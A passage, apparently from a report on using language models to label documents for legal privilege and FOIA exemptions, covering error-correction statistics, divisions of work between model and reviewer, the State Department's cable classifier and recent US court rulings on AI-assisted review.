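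An agency comparing departments could make a similar mistake. Suppose 10% of records are exempt in both departments and the model correctly flags 80% of those, but it wrongly flags 5% of the other records in the first department and 10% in the second. It then flags 17% of the second department's records. If the agency corrects that figure with the first department's error rates, it gets 16%, so the second department seems to have far more exempt material than the first when both have the same share.

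### Combining model labels with expert labels

Newer methods combine the model's labels on the whole collection with experts' labels on a small part of it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the model's count and subtracts the model's average error, which experts measure on a random sample.

Suppose experts in the privilege example label 1,900 documents from the whole collection. The model flagged 152 of these, 38 of them wrongly, and missed 7 privileged documents. It flagged 31 more documents than were actually privileged, or 1.6% of the sample. Subtracting this from the 8% it flagged across the collection gives an estimate that 6.4% of the collection is privileged, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Using the experts' labels alone, the margin would have been 1.1 points. The experts would have had to label about 4,800 documents to match PPI's margin.

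A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive:

Estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the collection − model's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the model's labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under the paper's assumptions. Both PPI and PPI++ also did better than Rogan–Gladen in the paper's simulations.

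These results assume that the experts' documents are a random sample of the collection and that their labels are correct. The older Rogan–Gladen correction can do better when the sample is unrepresentative. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases in the labelled sample. The paper's own calibration method was off by as much as 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within one point on average. However, when the sample matched the collection, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about nine times as wide as the calibration method's.

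Design-based supervised learning (DSL) allows the office to sample some documents more heavily than others, provided it knows each document's chance of selection and no document has a chance of zero. A statistical model first predicts the expert's label from the language model's label and other information, such as the sender or date. The method then corrects the predictions using the documents that experts have labelled:

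Corrected value = prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / chance of selection

The correction applies only to the sampled documents, and the rest keep their predictions. Suppose a document had a one-in-20 chance of selection and a predicted probability of 0.1, and an expert finds it privileged. Its corrected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1. That value is meaningless for a single document, but it makes the average right because the document also represents similar ones that nobody read. Reviewers can use the method to study patterns, such as whether one department's records are more often privileged after allowing for their dates. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, tested it on 18 text-classification tasks and found little bias, but warns that the method depends on accurate expert labels.

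In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared DSL and PPI on four sets of short texts, with labels from BERT and three language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With fewer than 200 expert labels, both methods became unstable. Above that number, both on average came closer to the right answer than expert labels alone, and DSL usually beat PPI. But on one collection of news articles, DSL did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They were estimating relationships between variables, so the threshold of 200 may not apply to a simple count.

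*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that prediction-powered inference (PPI) can make estimates worse when the model's labels are inaccurate. An office can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to check in advance how many fewer expert labels it would need with PPI. If the model's labels carry no information about the experts' labels, the formulas give the same sample size as without PPI.

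Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested what happens when the human labels also contain errors. They simulated collections of 50,000 items. Two reviewers labelled about 10% of each collection, and an adjudicator, whose labels count as correct, labelled some of those items. Hard items tended to mislead both reviewers. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true prevalence.

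| Labels used | Easy setting | Realistic setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model and reviewers' majority label | 81.7% | 57.0% | 43.4% |
| Model and adjudicator | 94.5% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Model, reviewers and adjudicator | 94.9% | 95.1% | 93.8% |

The reviewers' majority label gave nearly the right prevalence on average, but its intervals were much too narrow. The last row is Chew and Williams's own method, which uses the adjudicator's decisions to correct the reviewers' labels. In the realistic setting, its typical error was about 12% smaller than with the adjudicator's labels alone, but in the hard setting it was almost no smaller. The method requires the adjudicator to see some items on which the reviewers agreed, chosen with a known probability, so an office that sends only disagreements to a senior lawyer can't use it.

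All these methods estimate totals and patterns. They don't identify the 368 privileged documents that the model missed.

### Using a second model as a check

Because expert time is expensive, an office may want to have a second model label the audit sample instead. If the second model misses the same documents as the first, the audit will find no misses among the 1,500, and the estimated recall will be 100%.

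Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. These rates were at least about twice the study's baselines. More accurate models had more errors in common, so switching to a more accurate second model may not make the check more independent.

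An October 2026 test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Privilege labels have only two values, so two models that are both wrong about a document always agree. Comparing their labels therefore reveals only the errors they don't share. In the example, the first model missed 368 of 6,368 privileged documents. A second model with 94% recall and unrelated mistakes would miss only about 21 of those 368. If it missed half of them instead, the two models would agree on 184 wrong labels. An office can measure the overlap by running the second model on documents that experts have found the first one missed, but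 it needs many more than six such documents.

A second model can still help the experts decide where to look. They could reasonably sample more heavily from the documents that only the second model flags. They also need a random sample of the documents that neither model flagged, because any misses the models share will be among them.

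## Dividing the work between model and human reviewer

An audit estimates how many of a model's labels are wrong, but reviewers still have to find and correct the errors. They can only correct labels they look at, so the harm from a model's mistakes depends partly on how an office divides the work between the model and its reviewers.

### Three ways to divide the work

An office can have the model suggest labels while a person reads everything and makes each decision. It can also let the model clear documents that look low-risk, so that people read only the rest. Or people can label the documents first and have the model check their labels, and a second person then reads the passages where the model and the first reviewer differ.

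| | Model misses exempt text | Model flags releasable text | Person makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suggests, person decides | Person can catch it by reading the text without a highlight | Person can reject the suggestion | Nobody sees it |
| Model clears low-risk documents | Nobody sees it, except in a sample of cleared documents | Person can reject the flag | Nobody sees it |
| Model checks people's labels | No harm if the person had already found it | Second reader can dismiss it | Second reader sees it if the model's label differed |

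Reviewers have the best chance of catching what the model missed if they read everything, but a reviewer with a deadline may start to read only the highlighted passages. The model has then in effect cleared the rest, although the office's records show that a person reviewed the whole document.

Letting the model clear documents without human review saves the most time and suits material that is easy to recognise, such as newspaper articles. The errors that reviewers don't see are then all wrongful releases, and the office can estimate how many there are by checking a sample of the cleared documents. Letting a model withhold documents without review would be harder to justify, because a mistake might come to light only if a requester challenged a passage they couldn't read.

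Having the model check afterwards saves no time on the first review, but it can reveal the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers have marked 9,100 passages for release, and 100 of them are in fact exempt. A model that finds 80% of exempt passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 80 of the exempt passages and 900 that the reviewers had labelled correctly. A second reader would have to read 980 passages to correct 80 mistakes. If the model tends to miss the same passages as people and finds only half of the 100, the second reader would read 950 passages to correct 50 mistakes, and the office would release the other 50 exempt passages.

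The model should also check the passages that reviewers withheld, because if it can only propose more redactions, it will push the office towards withholding. It may find plain statements of fact that a cautious reviewer blacked out. Such disagreements can be well worth reading. In the subpoena study by Keeling and colleagues, the lead attorneys often sided with aiR when its issue codes differed from the original attorneys' codes.

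### How predictions changed reviewers' decisions in a UK study

*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) tested how a classifier's predictions affect the people who receive them. In sensitivity review, UK government departments check documents for sensitive information before sending them to a public archive. The eight participants knew freedom of information law and had a background in politics or international relations, but were not expert reviewers. They looked for personal information and information that could damage international relations.

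Each participant read 60 real government documents in three batches of 20. Government experts had labeled 5 documents in each batch as sensitive. For one batch, participants saw no predictions. For another, they saw simulated predictions about as accurate as those of classifiers at the time. These predictions identified 3 of the 5 sensitive documents and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 15. For the remaining batch, every prediction matched the expert's label. Participants saw each prediction before they read the document and did not know how accurate the predictions were.

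The counts in this table are totals for all eight participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares in the first two rows, and the speeds are adjusted for differences in document length and reading pace.

| | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 13 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Other documents correctly cleared | 82 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 93 of 120 |
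| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without predictions, the participants did no better than chance. The classifier's imperfect predictions made them more accurate and 72% faster, but the classifier alone would have found 24 of the 40 sensitive documents and cleared 96 of the other 120. So on average, the participants did not improve on the classifier's accuracy.

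The participants didn't simply copy the predictions, though. They overruled 33 of 160 even when every prediction was right. In the imperfect batch, the eight participants saw 40 wrong predictions in total. The paper doesn't report how often they accepted these, but the individual scores imply that they overruled at least 7. They could have overruled as many as 40, because overruling more wrong predictions and more correct ones would have given the same scores.

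The interface gave less protection against missing a sensitive document than against wrongly marking a safe one as sensitive. Participants had to highlight the sensitive text before they could properly agree that a document was sensitive. To agree that a document was safe, they had to write a comment but did not have to point to any text.

Each prediction also came with a confidence score. Participants tended to agree more with predictions that had higher scores, though the differences between individual levels were not statistically significant. The researchers had assigned the scores largely at random, so a high score was no reason to trust a prediction. If the tendency is real, an office should test whether its model's confidence scores track accuracy before it displays them.

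Wrong flags may also slow reviewers down. Participants read documents they judged not sensitive at 224 words a minute without predictions and at 288 when the classifier also predicted not sensitive. When the classifier had flagged the document as sensitive, they slowed to 188, probably because they went back to look for something they had missed. With only eight participants, neither difference was statistically significant.

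McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, give them predictions and leave riskier documents to experts. The results only weakly support this, because participants with imperfect predictions still missed 17 of 40 sensitive documents. Each level of help also seems to have used a different set of 20 documents, so part of the improvement could have come from easier documents.

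### The FOIA Assistant

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built the FOIA Assistant to suggest redactions and leave the decisions to an analyst. Its designers worked with three analysts from a federal agency who had 29 years of FOIA experience between them. Each analyst explained every redaction in a record that the agency had already processed. Their decisions depended on the type of record, who had asked for it and whether it concerned an open investigation. The requester's identity is not in the record, and the investigation's status may not be either, so a model that reads only the text can't take them into account.

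In a later workshop, the analysts resisted any feature that seemed to automate their professional judgement. They wanted help noticing sensitive information and exercising that judgement, and they sketched the first versions of the interface themselves.

The resulting program highlights deliberative language in blue, personal information in red and dollar amounts in green. An analyst can accept a suggestion by pressing the space bar, ticking a checkbox or using a menu, and can reject it from the menu or by clicking an X. Analysts can also ignore suggestions, or draw a box around text that the model missed. The program redacts only accepted suggestions and text that an analyst has boxed.

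The "Redact All" button accepts every suggestion in the current list, which the analyst can first narrow by keyword or exemption. This makes sense for a phone number that appears on 40 pages, because one decision covers every page. But the button also works on deliberative sentences, each of which needs its own decision. The program's classifier had a precision of 73% in the pooled test on the Clinton corpus, so accepting 100 such suggestions would redact about 27 sentences that were not deliberative. An office could avoid this by limiting the button to exact repeats of personal details.

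Several federal agencies were trying out the program in 2023. Its designers cited the UK study as reason to expect that it would make analysts faster and more accurate, but they left formal testing to later work.

### When an explanation helps

A language model can give a reason for each label it suggests. The reason is useful if it points the reviewer to a fact they can check and might otherwise have missed. For the letter from NOW Legal Defense in the Clinton corpus, the reason "the writer works for an outside organisation" would lead the reviewer to the letterhead, which settles the matter in seconds. The reason "this passage reflects candid predecisional deliberation" only repeats the legal test and would sound just as convincing beside a wrong label.

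Jason Baron, who labelled the Clinton corpus, takes a more favourable view of such reasons. In *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, he argues that ChatGPT-3.5's explanations were at least as good as those in typical agency decision letters. The model's explanations defined the privilege and cited cases, and many also described the officials' positions or the kind of proposal under discussion. A reviewer can check these descriptions against the document. The definition and the cases could accompany almost any deliberative passage, so they are little evidence that a particular label is right. The model's explanations may also compare well because the typical letter explains so little.

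When researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 wrong labels, it also wrote fluent arguments for them. A persuasive reason can change a reviewer's mind, and aiR's reasons seem to have led the expert to change some labels in the opioid study.

For important passages, the reviewer could record a label before the software shows the model's. The prompt could also require the model to quote the words it relied on and to name the sender, the recipient and the pending decision, or write "not stated" for any the document doesn't give. A reviewer who sees "not stated" for the pending decision knows to look it up.

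### The State Department's cables

The US State Department lets software clear some of its old diplomatic cables for declassification. The software is a conventional classifier trained on past human decisions. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the department's review division, described its results on the 121,536 classified cables from 1998 in an article for the American Historical Association:

| Software's decision | Cables | Share |
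|---|---|---|
| Needs no State Department exemption | 72,891 | 60% |
| Needs continued classification | 1,427 | 1% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% |

Human reviewers read the undecided cables. Charlston writes that they also confirm every decision to keep a cable classified, but Government Executive (2023) reported that they checked only a random subset of the cleared cables and a random subset of those kept classified. In both accounts, reviewers do not read most of the cleared cables.

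In a test on cables from 1997, 99.29% of the software's decisions to declassify were correct, compared with 81.43% of its decisions to keep a cable classified. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) quotes a press report that the software was as accurate as people "about 97-99% of the time". A single figure like that doesn't show that the software was less accurate when it decided to keep a cable classified.

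Even with the 99.29% figure, the software may have cleared a large share of the cables that needed protection. If the figure is the share of cleared cables that human reviewers had also cleared, and the same rates held for 1998, about 520 of the 72,891 cleared cables needed protection. The software would have correctly held back about 1,160, so among the cables it decided without help, it would have cleared about 31% of those that needed protection. People may well have found many more such cables in the undecided group, so the whole process probably did better. But a random check of 1% of the cleared cables would have contained only about five of the 520.

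Charlston reported in 2023 that the software had cut the labour of reviewing cables by more than 60%, even counting the data scientists' time. According to the State Department's slides, *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and reduced the volume that people had to review by 80%. The slides describe this as full deployment and list a separate tool for matching FOIA requests as in production.

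The department's approach may be reasonable for cables about 25 years old, many of which have lost their sensitivity. Recent emails about undecided policy carry a different risk, and whether the deliberative process privilege covers them depends on facts that may not appear in the text.

### What other offices do

In early 2025, only 50 of 269 agencies (18.6%) reported using AI or machine learning for FOIA work, according to *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025) by the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman. OGIS describes this as use in "FOIA processing", but it asked only about organising records to help staff find the responsive ones, so the figure doesn't show how many agencies used software to label exemptions.

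Volunteers for MuckRock, a website that helps people file records requests, read 120 agency reports from 2023 and 2024. According to Information Today, they found few agencies testing AI, though some used machine learning to remove duplicates or detect confidential information. The Justice Department later asked agencies specifically about tools that automate record processing. The section on that question in its *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025* gives three examples, none of which labels records: an online portal, a timer for deadlines and identity-checking software.

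Use has probably grown since then. Robles reported that the health department has been testing AI in its FOIA work. Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026) covers a panel, sponsored by the software company Casepoint, at which officials from the Army and other agencies described turning to AI to manage their records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the Air Force's Project Battering Ram is digitising hundreds of classification guides so that software can eventually make "classification decisions on its own".

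The US National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists Google's Gemini as in production for summarising and drafting, which are ordinary office tasks. Archivists there still check presidential emails for exempt material by hand, according to *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026). In the UK, McDonald and colleagues, citing a 2016 National Archives report, wrote in 2020 that people would go on reviewing all government documents for the foreseeable future.

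### Baron's case for adoption and the objections

Baron's argument rests mainly on the volume of requests and records. Baron and Wilczek point out that the federal backlog of FOIA requests grew from 71,790 in fiscal 2012 to 222,328 in fiscal 2024. The Food and Drug Administration said it needed 55 years to process a single request. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them to the public. The Justice Department counted a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, up 13.7% in a year, according to its *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*.

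These figures show that the present system is failing many requesters, since most have little use for a record that arrives decades later. They are a good reason to use software that finds records and removes duplicates, but they don't show that a model labels exemptions accurately enough to save time safely. Baron writes that older classifiers identified deliberative material about 70% of the time. That matches the classifiers' cross-validation scores on the Clinton corpus, but they did worse on files from a new custodian.

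Baron also says people should review the exemption decisions and the text of any letter the software drafts, including the cases it cites. He supports considering guidance on telling requesters when an agency has used AI, and he says agencies should not use AI as a reason to eliminate FOIA staff.

Agencies are already losing the staff who would review a model's labels. OGIS's *2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) compares 25 large departments and agencies over one year and finds that full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% while backlogs rose by 27%. The State Department lost 26% of its FOIA staff and the Education Department 54%. OGIS doesn't blame AI for the cuts. With a longer queue, though, an analyst has more reason to accept the model's label without checking it. OGIS insists that AI can't replace a professional's judgement about exemptions and foreseeable harm.

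Transparency groups worry that outsiders won't be able to tell how an agency used the software. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help* warns that the growing use of trade-secret claims could extend to AI systems bought from contractors. The Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) summarises Ronald Capaldi's proposal for audits of the algorithms and public explanations of how agencies use them. Capaldi also wants the law to stop agencies from using the trade-secret exemption to hide contractors' procedures. Dent fears that AI will lead agencies to withhold more.

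Some open-records advocates do not object. A former member of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, writing in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA*, praises the State Department's careful use of technology. The committee voted for further study without recommending or opposing particular uses.

Baron and these critics agree on much, including the need for disclosure. Whether the human review he relies on would catch the model's mistakes is a harder question, but an office can test it. It could plant 100 errors among the model's real suggestions, 50 of them false flags and 50 exempt passages with the highlight removed, and count how many of each its analysts correct. It would have to keep a list of the planted errors and reverse any that remained before releasing the records. If analysts corrected 45 of the false flags but only 20 of the missing highlights, the office would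 know that they were reading the suggestions and skipping much of the text between them.

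## Documenting the review for courts and requesters

Even an office that knows its model's error rate may have to defend a single label to someone who wants the document. In US litigation, that person is usually the opposing party, and if the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. Under FOIA, it is the requester. Neither can read the withheld documents, so the office has to describe each one without revealing its contents, but in enough detail for them to assess the claim of privilege or exemption.

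### Privilege logs and the lawyer's signature

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds a responsive document as privileged must say so and describe the document. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the privilege claimed. Since December 2025 the rules have required the parties to discuss early in the case how and when they will disclose what they withhold as privileged. They can agree, for example, to log routine emails with outside lawyers as a group.

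A model can copy the date and names from an email and draft the description for the privilege log. A lawyer still has to check the facts that make the email privileged, such as whether its author wrote it as the company's lawyer or as its commercial director. If the opponent challenges the entry, the party claiming the privilege has to prove those facts, often with a sworn statement from someone who knows them. The model's label would not count as proof, however accurate the model was on a test set.

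A privilege log also lets an opponent spot only one kind of error, which is a document that the model may have wrongly flagged as privileged. The log won't list privileged documents that the model missed, because the opponent will have received them.

A lawyer must also sign the party's response to a request for documents. Under Rule 26(g), the signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can impose sanctions if the lawyer did not. The rule has never required anyone to read every document. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* argues that when a model decides what is responsive, the inquiry consists mostly of writing the prompt, sampling and keeping validation records. A lawyer who can't explain those choices will have trouble defending the signature.

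From 1 January 2027, lawyers in California must take reasonable steps to verify what generative AI produces and must tell the court if they used it for a document they submit, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). The statute doesn't specify how much use triggers the duty to disclose, so it is unclear whether a lawyer who files a privilege log with a motion must disclose that a model drafted the entries.

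### When a privileged document gets out

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a party that discloses privileged material in federal litigation keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the party promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The committee that drafted the rule noted in 2007 that screening with advanced analytical software might count as reasonable steps to prevent disclosure, depending on the circumstances. The committee did not have language models in mind, but its reasoning does not exclude them.

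In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a 2008 Maryland case, the defendants failed this kind of test. They had screened their files with about 70 search terms and then produced 165 documents that they later said were privileged. They could not show who had chosen the terms, why, or whether anyone had sampled the results, and the judge ruled that they had waived the privilege. The decision came a few months before Rule 502 took effect, but the judge also asked whether the precautions had been reasonable. A party that lost its prompt and never tested its model would be in much the same position today.

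A party that did test its model may face a different objection. If the office in the earlier audit example produces everything its model passed, including an estimated 368 privileged documents, the opponent could argue that it knowingly disclosed them. The office could answer that Rule 502(b) requires only reasonable steps and that its review found 94% of the privileged documents. No court appears to have set a recall figure that counts as reasonable, or to have ruled on privilege labels assigned by a language model.

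A court order under Rule 502(d) avoids most of this argument. The judge can order that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege, and the order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. An agreement between the parties binds only them unless a judge makes it an order. The order should state that it applies however careful the party was, because some judges have applied the 502(b) test when the wording was vague. A party that intends to rely on a model for privilege review should get such an order before producing anything.

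FOIA itself has no comparable procedure for taking documents back, and a requester may post a released email online before the agency notices the mistake.

### What an agency has to prove

An agency answering a FOIA request marks its deletions with the exemption it relies on and tells the requester how to appeal. It doesn't normally send a detailed log, and it usually gives its full justification only if the requester sues. The court then decides afresh whether the exemption applies, and the agency has the burden of proof. Agencies generally meet that burden with sworn declarations and a *Vaughn* index, named after a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision, which itemises the withheld material and explains why the exemption covers each item. The judge can also read the documents in private.

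Take the policy aide's email from the matched pairs, "I think we should drop the reporting requirement", sent on 3 March, a week before the agency decided. A model that saw only the email could supply part of the index entry:

| The agency must show that | For the aide's email | Can the model tell from the email? |
|---|---|---|
| The record is internal | An aide wrote to the deputy director | Usually, if the header or signature gives their jobs |
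| It is predecisional | The agency decided on 10 March | No |
| It is deliberative | The aide recommends dropping a requirement | Yes |
| No more of it can be released | The agency can release the date and names but not the sentence | Mostly |
| Release would cause foreseeable harm | Someone must explain what would happen if this email came out now | No |

The D.C. Circuit has refused to accept stock sentences of the kind a model could easily write for the last row, such as "disclosure would discourage candid discussion". In *Machado Amadis v. State Department* (2020), it accepted a more specific explanation about forms on which Justice Department lawyers recorded their views of pending FOIA appeals. The department had explained how releasing those particular forms would make the lawyers less frank with the senior officials who decided the appeals.

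An official writing something similar about the aide's email would need to know whether the agency is still arguing about reporting requirements and how much of the argument is already public. A model given those facts could help with the drafting, but the official would still have to decide whether the harm was likely and swear to the declaration. High recall on the Clinton corpus wouldn't help the agency with this, because the corpus's labels leave out foreseeable harm.

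The index doesn't have to identify who or what first suggested a withholding. Courts presume that agencies' declarations are made in good faith and rarely let requesters question officials or demand internal files about the search, so a requester may never learn that a model was involved unless the agency volunteers it.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In January 2026, lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News) that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. On 30 June, Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, signed an order that came close to declaring this use reasonable.

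The plaintiffs, who subscribe to LinkedIn Premium, allege that LinkedIn used a monopoly to overcharge them. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents. On 15 May LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them it would run Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each of aiR's categories. aiR had 204,444 documents to review.

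The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run aiR on all the files of its 19 custodians. They also asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking aiR's work. Judge Beeler denied all of these requests.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had not shown any deficiency in the search strings. If they had shown that the strings were too narrow, she wrote, their concern "might be warranted". She relied on two decisions, from 2013 and 2020, that had allowed parties to narrow a collection with search terms before using older TAR software. DLA Piper (2026) identifies the decisions as *Biomet* and *Livingston v. City of Chicago*. She also considered the cost. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, and all 19 would have had several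 terabytes.

Beeler turned down the request for error figures for two reasons. LinkedIn had already done what the earlier order required, because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed it. The plaintiffs were also asking for discovery on discovery, which is evidence about how the other side searched rather than about the dispute. Courts allow this only if the requesting party points to a specific deficiency in what it received, and the only one the plaintiffs had identified was the number of documents in the review. Beeler told the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days and left the plaintiffs free to return to court about them. ComplexDiscovery found no further order on the strings by early August.

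Andrew Peck, the retired judge who first approved TAR in 2012, and his colleague Reema Holz call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI making the final responsiveness calls. That is a fair description of what happened, but the plaintiffs never asked Beeler to stop aiR from making those calls, so she had no reason to decide whether it made them well enough. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that courts will treat generative AI review as TAR. Other courts may well do so, but Beeler's order doesn't bind them. The order also doesn't describe how LinkedIn would review for privilege. A British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, when it neither required nor forbade AI-assisted review and described it as an aid to human reviewers.

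Under the order, the plaintiffs must find a specific gap in LinkedIn's production before they can see an estimate of elusion, which only LinkedIn has the documents to make. They can look for email threads with missing replies, or for documents that a third party produced and LinkedIn did not. They also had the search strings, so they could have pointed out a missing product name or nickname. But if aiR applied one part of the request incorrectly and rejected every document about it, there might be no visible gap.

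The figures might not have settled much either. A team's own check can badly overstate its recall, as it did in the opioid study. An elusion estimate for LinkedIn's 204,444 documents would not cover documents the search strings had already excluded.

### An expert's prompts

A federal court in Connecticut reached the opposite result in November in a dispute involving an expert witness. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing companies linked to Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven, and hired the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes as an expert. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes how Oreskes's research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for her to read. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve".

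The defendants asked for the prompts. CLF said it had stored no experimental prompts. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF later said the court was ordering it to hand over something that did not exist. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, CLF had told the magistrate judge that Oreskes used search terms, not prompts, but her assistant's declaration mentioned "prompts". In May the magistrate judge ordered CLF to disclose any further prompts or confirm after a diligent search that there were none, and warned of sanctions if that confirmation turned out to be untrue. Mayer Brown (2026) described this as apparently the first federal decision to make an expert disclose AI prompts as part of the method behind an opinion.

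On 20 November the district judge, Vernon Oliver, upheld the order and added a second ground. An expert's report must state the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver held that the prompts used to choose which documents Oreskes read are part of that basis. CLF has until 18 December to comply.

Shell had argued that AI is "not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts, Shell Contends* (2026). In Beeler, the court also applied existing rules, but the party using AI won. The results differ because expert witnesses are subject to different rules. An expert offers an opinion to the court, and the other side is entitled to test how the expert formed it. LinkedIn was only answering a request for documents, so it owed the plaintiffs nothing more than the documents.

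It is still a little odd that LinkedIn's opponents, who were less able than Shell's side to check the model's results, also had less right to ask about them. Shell's side already had the documents that GPT-4o had searched, since the defendants had produced them, and with the prompts it could rerun the search and see what Oreskes never read. LinkedIn's opponents had neither the rejected documents nor the error rates.

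### How much to disclose

Parties can agree to share much more than a judge would order. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same district in which the parties agreed to exchange prompts, validation results and elusion rates. If one side used another filter before the model, the other side could compare the numbers with and without that filter and sample the documents it excluded. The order in *Schulte* rested on a 2023 agreement that covered only the use of TAR, and the plaintiffs never tried to amend it. The *Cerebras* terms came from the parties, so they are weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a party that objected, although Minerva26 presents the cases as a split between two judges over whether generative AI review is TAR.

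Opponents have a good reason to ask for the prompt's definition of a responsive document as well as the error rates. Suppose they requested everything about discounts to hospitals, but the producing party's prompt covers only signed discount agreements. Experts using the same definition find 100 agreements, of which the model flagged 90, so the party reports a recall of 90%. If the collection also holds 100 emails negotiating discounts and the model flagged none of them, it found only 90 of 200 responsive documents, and its actual recall is 45%. The validation figures would not reveal this, because the experts used the same narrow definition to label the documents.

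Producing parties object that disclosing prompts would show how their lawyers think. A prompt for privilege review may name the lawyers on a sensitive matter and the issues they advised on, and abandoned drafts may show which topics worried them. Work-product protection could well cover this. Arnold & Porter (2026) finds that courts deciding whether AI prompts are protected ask the same questions as before, such as whether someone prepared the material for litigation and whether it reflects a lawyer's or party's reasoning. There are few rulings, though. Charlotin's database of decisions on disclosing AI prompts and outputs had nine entries in May, and the best known concern people using chatbots to prepare their own cases, or experts like Oreskes.

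The time required is a weaker objection to sharing results than to producing them. Labelling the 1,900 documents in the earlier audit would take considerable time, but a party that has already done it can email the table of counts. Lawyers are probably more worried that any figure they share could lead to an argument about the sample or the target.

A reasonable compromise in litigation would be to disclose the definition of responsiveness, the search terms and other exclusions, and the validation counts, but withhold the drafts and anything about privilege strategy. This would give the opponent enough information to spot an overly narrow definition or a missing group of files. The parties should agree on this before the review starts, when neither side knows whether the counts will help or hurt its case.

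Agencies have less room to refuse to disclose their prompts, because a prompt that an agency writes for FOIA work is normally an agency record that people can request. The agency might protect early drafts under Exemption 5, and a contractor might claim its own part of the prompt as a trade secret. But agencies generally can't use the deliberative process privilege to withhold the rules they actually apply, and a final prompt with instructions on when a model should withhold a passage looks very much like such a rule.

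Court orders may also limit which tools a party can use on the other side's confidential documents. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court barred uploads unless the provider's contract forbids it to train on the data (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). On 2 December a Kansas judge ruled that a man defending himself against Airbnb had broken such an order by giving OpenAI's Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive. The order required written safeguards before he submitted the files to an AI tool. He said he had uploaded nothing, but the judge counted access as submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

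### The record to keep

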